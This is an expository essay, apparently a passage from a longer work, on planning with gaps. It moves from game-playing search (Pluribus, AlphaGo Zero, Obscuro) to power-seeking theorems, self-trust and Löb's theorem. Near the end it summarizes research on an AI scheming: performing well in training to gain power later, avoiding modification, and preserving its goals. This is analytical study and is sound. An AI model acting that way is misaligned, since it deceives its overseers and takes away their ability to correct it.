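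Pluribus did not search to the end of the hand, so it also had to make assumptions about how players would continue after the search stopped. Assuming that opponents will play one fixed strategy can hide a weakness. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who assumes that her opponent will always choose at random will think that always playing rock is as good as anything else, but her opponent can then switch to paper. Pluribus therefore allowed each player four ways of continuing: the blueprint, and versions of it that folded, called or raised more often. This let the search account for the risk of one-sided strategies.

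### More than two players

Pluribus had no safety guarantee, because the proof for two players relies on one player's gain being the other's loss. With three players, a change by one can move money between the other two. Suppose player 1's new move shifts $1 from player 2 to player 3. Player 2 could now gain $1 by changing her own move, so the three strategies are no longer stable. But checking whether she can do better than she did under the blueprint wouldn't detect this, because the change would only recover the $1 she lost.

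Li and Huang (2026), in *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games*, proved the first conditional guarantee for three or more independent players. They measure the "gap" in a set of strategies (not a gap in a plan) by the most that any one player could gain by switching. If one player revises the blueprint within a subgame, then

new gap ≤ old gap + A + Θ + ΣM + ε.

A is what the player could have gained in the subgame by improving on the blueprint, and ε is the part of that gain the revision missed. M is how much more an opponent could get by replying perfectly to the revision than the blueprint's value, summed over all opponents. Θ limits how much the players' total winnings can change, and is zero in poker unless the house takes a share.

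The program can calculate this limit after each revision and keep the blueprint if the limit is too high. In three-player Kuhn poker, a tiny game, a standard method of solving subgames raised the gap by more than 0.02 of the opening stake in 29 percent of revisions. In the somewhat larger Leduc poker, it did so in 2 percent. The check rejected all of these harmful revisions. It also rejected many harmless ones, accepting 41 percent of all revisions in Kuhn and 86 percent in Leduc. In six-player Kuhn, the check took 27 seconds, while the solving took 170 minutes.

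Li and Huang suggest adding the check to programs like Pluribus. But their theorem covers only searches that continue to the end of the game, and Pluribus's searches stopped early. Extending the theorem to such searches is the main problem they leave open.

### How much search added in Go

In a game where nothing is hidden, such as Go, looking ahead during play can make a program much stronger. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, and its neural network can suggest a move immediately. When it played those suggestions without looking ahead, its Elo rating was 3,055. (Elo is a scale on which the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.) When it looked ahead, its rating was 5,185, which *truth from zero* (2017) puts more than 1,500 points above the best human players.

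Search during play therefore added 2,130 points. If the Elo formula holds over so wide a difference, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. The network had learned from searches during training, so its own 3,055 points also depended partly on search.

### Chess in the fog

In Fog of War chess, players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to, and they win by capturing the king. Methods like Libratus's have to account for every position that the players cannot jointly rule out. There can be 10¹⁸ of these, compared with at most about 1.6 million combinations of private cards in two-player hold'em.

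*General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) presents a program called Obscuro, which lists the positions consistent with its observations, usually no more than a million, and picks a few hundred at random. It then searches from those and ignores positions that matter only in long chains of reasoning about what each player thinks the other thinks. An ignored position could occasionally change which move is best, so the method lacks the guarantee that safe subgame solving has in poker.

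Obscuro won 16 of 20 games of Fog of War chess against the top-ranked human player, who had a night to study the first ten games before playing the rest. It also scored 97 percent in 100 games against other people and 85 percent in 1,000 games against the best earlier program. It ran on consumer hardware. Zhang and Sandholm describe Fog of War chess as the largest turn-based game, measured by the amount of hidden information, in which a program has surpassed humans.

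Obscuro has no blueprint and chooses all its moves during play, but it judges positions with a ready-made evaluation function from Stockfish, a leading program for ordinary chess. When Zhang and Sandholm replaced that function with a crude count of pieces and visible squares, the full version scored 82 percent against the weakened one, a difference of about 260 Elo points. They also played versions with different time limits against each other. A version with 1/8 of a second scored 56 percent against one with 1/16, and a version with 16 seconds scored 52 percent against one with 8. The eight doublings from 1/16 of a second to 16 seconds add up to about 240 points, so using Stockfish's function instead of the crude count improved play about as much as 256 times more thinking time.

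### What most strategic situations lack

These programs could prepare so well because they had the rules. Pluribus could repeatedly replay a simulated hand with a different action and compute exactly what would have happened. London's planners cannot build a flood barrier at Gravesend Reach, observe it for fifty years, and then go back and try Long Reach. *Look-ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games* (2025) studies programs that have to learn their model of the game, but an error in such a model can distort every search that relies on it.

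The payoffs were also known and the losses limited. In the format DeepStack played, a player could lose at most 200 big blinds in a hand, and both players began the next one with full stacks, whereas a driver stranded on a road with no spare tires can't start over.

Human opponents may also need longer than a match to find a weakness. Brown and Sandholm note that programs beat top players at the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft 2, but that people learned to beat the programs with more experience. The designers had used training methods that do not guarantee an unbeatable strategy even in a two-sided game.

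Outside games, it is also hard to know how much the other side could get from its alternatives. Safe subgame solving requires an estimate of this value for every hand the opponent might hold, and Libratus's designers could check their estimates in smaller games that a computer can solve exactly. A company negotiating with a supplier has to guess what the supplier's other customers would pay, and may never learn how accurate its guess was.

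## Does greater ability let an agent plan less?

The poker programs could leave much of their play open because they were good at filling it in later. Likewise, an experienced cook can start dinner with less of a plan than a beginner because she can work out the rest at the stove.

With the earlier payoffs (10 for a good completion of an open plan, −5 for a bad one and 4 for a settled plan), a beginner who fills the gap well half the time should take the settled plan. An expert who fills it well 95 percent of the time expects 9.25 from the open one.

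But the expert is also better at planning ahead, so she gains from leaving a gap only if she will learn something in the meantime or if preparing for every case would take too long. In Bolton and Faure-Grimaud's model, quick thinkers postpone more but gain very little by it. Greater ability often makes a detailed plan unnecessary, but that doesn't mean that making one is a mistake.

A capable agent might also begin with steps that would help with almost any way of completing the plan, such as saving money, and decide later how to use the results.

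### Steps that help with almost any goal

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, give this idea a mathematical form. Their agent moves between a finite number of states, each of which brings some reward. They define its power in state s as

(1 − γ)/γ × E[ V(s) − R(s) ],

where R(s) is the reward in that state, V(s) is the most the agent can collect from there on, and γ is the weight it gives to a reward one step later. E averages over the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for where the agent already is, and the fraction in front turns a total over an endless future into an average.

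Suppose an agent must choose between two paths. One leads to a single state that it can never leave, such as being switched off. The other leads to a room with two states, and the agent can stay in whichever it prefers. If each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the single state has a power of 1/2. The room has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of its two rewards. A room with n states has a power of n / (n + 1), the same formula as for the best of several open branches.

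The theorem concerns how many goals favor each way. There are six possible assignments of the rewards 3, 2 and 1 to the three states, and the single state gets the 3 in two of them. In the other four, the room is better for an agent that cares about its long-run average reward. Turner and colleagues prove a general version for forks where the ways lead to separate sets of long-run outcomes and the larger set contains a copy of the smaller. Whatever the rewards, at least as many of their rearrangements favor the larger set as favor the smaller. In Pac-Man, for example, dying leads to one final screen and staying alive leaves thousands of outcomes within reach, so most reward functions favor staying alive, even those unrelated to the game's score.

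If only one state has any reward, the share of rearrangements that favor a route equals the share of end states that route keeps open, which is again Rosenhead's robustness score.

Each agent in the theorem knows its own rewards and follows an optimal policy, which is a complete contingent plan, so the theorem does not show that able agents leave gaps in their plans. Only an observer is unsure what the agent wants. The result helps a planner with gaps when she does not yet know what she will want, which puts her in the observer's position.

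The theorem also assumes that the agent sees everything and acts perfectly. Turner and Tadepalli relax both assumptions in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* and find the same tendency in many imperfect decision procedures, as long as changing the goal can redirect the procedure toward different outcomes. Turner and colleagues also give an example in which seeking power is not the best way to achieve most goals. This can happen because a position's power is an average over goals, so a few goals that benefit enormously from the position can raise its power even if most goals are better served elsewhere.

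### Why counting options is not enough

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that these counts are weak evidence of what any real agent will do. Suppose designers replace the switched-off state with eight connected states in which the agent counts sheep, and the agent can never leave the group. The highest of the ten rewards now falls among those eight states in 80 percent of assignments, up from a third when there was only the switched-off state. If the count predicts behavior, designers can make most agents harmless by adding such states. If a sensible agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same, the number of states was poor evidence.

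Thorstad adds that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. Turner and colleagues acknowledge part of this, noting that designers try to specify good rewards rather than picking them at random. Thorstad also points out that something can be useful to an agent without the agent doing whatever it takes to get it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

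In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a limited version of the claim. He compares options by the probabilities an agent could give to different final outcomes after taking each one. If one option allows everything another does and more, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to take the first. If the first option also widens what the agent can achieve in every direction, the agent is almost certain to take it, and would even accept a small risk to get it.

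Most choices are not like that, because each step closes something off. In one of Tarsney's examples, going up gives outcome X with probability 1/2, Y with 1/3 and Z with 1/6. Going down leads to a choice between two gambles. The first gives X with probability 1/3, Y with 1/2 and Z with 1/6, and the second gives X with 1/6, Y with 2/3 and Z with 1/6. An agent goes up if it prefers X to Y and down if it prefers Y to X, and with random goals these preferences are equally likely. Going down is therefore no more likely even though it offers more choice, because the extra gamble attracts only agents that would have gone down anyway.

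Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options without some information about the agent's goals. The concept of power is more useful for predicting what an agent will do if it has a good chance of absolute power, since being able to bring about anything includes every other set of possibilities. For an ordinary planner, the rule "keep your options open" often won't settle which option to choose, so she will have to work out some of what she wants.

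In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow finds that agents with random desires are biased toward choices that leave less to chance. This fits the idea that an agent has more reason to leave open what it will decide itself than what depends on luck.

### Predicting success without predicting the moves

A passenger taking a cab to the airport in an unfamiliar city cannot predict the turns but can be confident of arriving. The passenger needs to know where the driver is trying to go and that the driver knows the city. Similarly, a spectator who cannot guess a chess champion's next move can still predict that the champion will beat a weaker opponent, and a loss would prove the prediction wrong.

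The thing being predicted doesn't need much intelligence. A thermostat set to 20°C makes a room's temperature predictable even if nobody knows when the heating will come on. In each case, something corrects for disturbances on the way to a known result.

A partial plan often relies on predicting that someone will reach a goal without predicting how. "Take a cab to the airport" leaves out the route because the driver will find one. The case is harder when the planner relies on her own later, better judgment. A chess player who decides to think for another minute can't know which move she will find, since otherwise she wouldn't need the minute. She has to trust that her further thinking will be aimed at winning.

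Yudkowsky (2016), in *Vingean reflection*, describes the same problem for an agent that designs a successor or rewrites its own code. The agent has to approve the new version without knowing exactly what it will do. Similarly, the programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue could not foresee its moves against Garry Kasparov, but they understood how it searched for them, so they had good reason to believe it would look for winning moves and play well.

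### Can an agent prove that its later self is reliable?

In *Vingean Reflection*, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute tried to make this kind of trust precise. They asked how an agent can reason reliably about future versions of itself that are much more intelligent than it is.

Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove that an action is safe, and its later self will follow the same rule. The agent would like to conclude that whatever its later self does will be safe, because the later self will have proved it. This assumes that anything the later self proves is true. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a consistent system that includes arithmetic cannot prove that all its own proofs are reliable. The agent therefore cannot justify the assumption if its later self uses the same axioms. It can trust a later self with weaker axioms,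 but that self can trust only one with still weaker axioms, and after enough handovers the axioms cannot be weakened further.

Loosening the rules can lead to the opposite failure, which *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) calls the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent has to press a button on some day, no matter which. It reasons that if it doesn't press the button today, tomorrow's self will make sure the button gets pressed, so it waits. Each later self reasons the same way, so the agent never presses the button.

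Yudkowsky (2013) reports a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong about such endless trust. If each theory in an infinite chain extends ordinary arithmetic and proves the next one sound, then all of them are true only of "nonstandard" number systems, which contain extra numbers beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on. Such a theory could imply that the button gets pressed on a day numbered by one of these extra numbers, which would never come.

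The paradox disappears if the agent has a reason not to wait. If pressing the button is worth 100 today and loses 1 percent of its value each day, waiting until tomorrow brings at most 99, so the agent presses it now. A deadline also works. There are logical fixes too. According to *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, a modified version of one self-trusting design avoids the paradox that affects the original.

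Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem* is sceptical of the obstacle, which applies even to an agent that never changes. An agent that needed a proof of its own reliability would have no reason to value its continued existence. People rely on their later judgement without such a proof, which suggests looking for a weaker kind of trust.

### Trust in degrees

*Logical Induction* (2016) describes a logical inductor, a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them by computing longer. Its present estimates come to match its predictions of its later estimates, so it stops giving a quantity a low estimate today while predicting a high one tomorrow.

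Suppose an agent's inductor gives a statement a probability of 70 percent, and the agent expects further thought to move this to either 95 or 20 percent. The higher figure must have a probability of two thirds for the average to be 70. Suppose also that acting on the statement yields 10 if it is true and −10 if it is false, so acting now is worth 4 on average. If the agent thinks first, it will act only if the probability rises to 95 percent, when acting is worth 9. Thinking first is therefore worth 6 on average, 2 more than acting now. This gain is the value of flexibility, with the agent's own thinking as the signal, and the agent can calculate it without knowing what it will conclude.

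The self-trust theorem adds that, roughly,

P(statement, given that my later self's probability is above p) ≥ p.

If an inductor learned that its later self was more than 90 percent sure of something, it would be about that sure now. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains that this holds only if the inductor can access its later beliefs with limited precision. Exact access would cause trouble with sentences such as "my later self will give this sentence a probability below one half", which is false if the later self gives it a probability of one half or more.

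These guarantees hold in the long run and don't specify how much thinking is enough. They also concern what an agent believes, not whether it acts on those beliefs. When the time comes, Professor Procrastinate may know that he should write the review and still not write it.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a similar principle for people, that your confidence in something now should equal the confidence you expect to have later. Briggs notes in *Distorted Reflection* that this principle faces many apparent counterexamples. For example, someone who expects that tonight she will be drunk and sure she can drive should not be sure now that she will be able to. A planner should defer to its later self if that self will have learned more, but not if its judgement will be worse.

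Another approach is to check each change instead of trusting the later self in general. Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, proposes requiring self-modifying programs to supply a proof with every modification. A later version could then be more inventive than the earlier one and still keep whatever properties the proofs cover.

### Which questions can wait for better thinkers?

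Some researchers who study how to prepare for advanced AI want to leave many of their questions to later thinkers. They argue that there are more questions than people can now work on, and that AI will increase the world's capacity for this research a hundredfold. They guess that this might take about five years, with a range of one and a half to 15. Work done now on questions that can wait will hardly matter by then, so they would postpone questions such as how to divide up distant galaxies. They would concentrate on questions that bear on decisions people will face before then, including which early actions will be hard to reverse. They would still do a little work on the postponed questions, in case they have misjudged what can wait.

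A critic accepted the reasoning but thought the researchers gave it too much weight. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a hundred times as much work will be done later, and otherwise no more will be done. Work done now keeps its full value if no more follows and less than 1 percent of it otherwise, so its expected value falls by about half. The best question in one area can easily be more than twice as valuable as the best in another, so this discount will often leave the ranking unchanged. If the chance of later work is 90 percent, the value falls to about a tenth.

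The critic also worked out how to divide the effort among questions. If each doubling of the work on a question adds the same benefit, the best amount of work is proportional to the chance that no help will come. For example, three equally important questions with 0, 50 and 90 percent chances of later help should get 100, 50 and 10 hours.

The two sides disagree mostly about how high that chance can be. The critic doubted that it often exceeds 90 percent, because outsiders may lack access to the best systems, people may need the answers sooner than expected, or AI may improve at engineering long before it improves at philosophy. One of the researchers replied that a higher figure is safe for some questions. For example, someone living before the industrial revolution could have confidently predicted that people would be much better placed to think about space travel by the time anyone went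 to the moon.

The researcher also thought a simple discount could mislead, since work done now matters mainly in the futures where help fails to arrive. If early work would do twice as much good in those futures as the original estimate assumed, that would cancel out a 50 percent discount. Some preparation also takes time no matter how much thinking can be done later. Building a system to monitor diseases, or a coalition to support a policy, has to start before anyone has worked out the ideal version.

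### Power first, purpose later

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) considers whether an AI might perform well in training to gain power later, without a clear idea of what it wants the power for. People often seek money or status in this way, expecting to figure out later what to do with it. An AI might likewise expect to do better by its own values, whatever they turn out to be, if it avoids being modified and watches for chances to gain resources.

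This is about as coarse as a plan can get, because the goal itself is a gap. Carlsmith thinks the case adds little to the more familiar ones. If the AI wants power because it is unsure of its goals, it is reasoning about option value, much as an AI with definite goals would. If it values power for its own sake, it has a specific goal, and the argument that many goals lead to the same behavior is no longer a reason to expect power-seeking. He allows that there may be hazy cases in between, but warns that the comparison with people may be misleading.

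If Tarsney is right, an agent with vague goals can't leave them vague indefinitely. It can gather money as long as money helps with whatever it might want, but eventually it will face options it can't rank without knowing more about what it wants.

### What ability cannot replace

Greater ability can make an irreversible early step matter more. At the fork with the two-state room, an agent that picked its final state at random would average 1/2 whichever way it went. A perfect chooser would average 2/3 in the room and 1/2 in the single state, so it would lose 1/6 on average by going to the single state. With nine states in the room, it would lose 0.4.

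An agent also can't learn facts by thinking if it has no evidence about them. A cleverer planner might make a better forecast from the same data, but the data limit how much better. If London needs five years of sea-level measurements, a brilliant engineer who arrives in the fifth year can't replace the four years that nobody recorded, so someone has to decide early what to measure.

An able rival can cancel the advantage of greater ability. On the Elo scale, a chess player rated 400 points above her opponent can expect to score about 91 percent. If the opponent improves by 400 points, her expected score falls to 50 percent, even though she plays as well as before. A spectator could no longer predict that she will win, and she could no longer assume it when deciding how much of her opening to prepare.

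Leaving gaps is also a problem if the agent's aims might change, because she will fill them to suit her later aims. Suppose the expert would complete the open plan well 99 percent of the time if her aims stayed the same, but there is a 50 percent chance that they will change and she will then choose the completion that is bad by her present standards. The chance of a good completion is 49.5 percent, so the open plan is worth about 2.4 and she should take the settled one. Tarsney avoids this problem by assuming that his agents are certain their aims will stay the same.

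Gallow finds that agents with random desires tend to preserve them, and Carlsmith sees no strong reason why an agent unsure of its goals would be more willing to let others change them. A person who is uncertain about morality still doesn't want to be brainwashed. But *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, whose authors include Helena Ward and Jen Semler, argues that rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals, because an agent that has dropped a goal isn't failing to pursue anything it still wants. If that is right, an agent that leaves a plan open can't rely on its later self's rationality to protect the plan's purpose. It may have to settle more now, or limit what its later self can do, as the woman did when she left the cheese with a neighbor.
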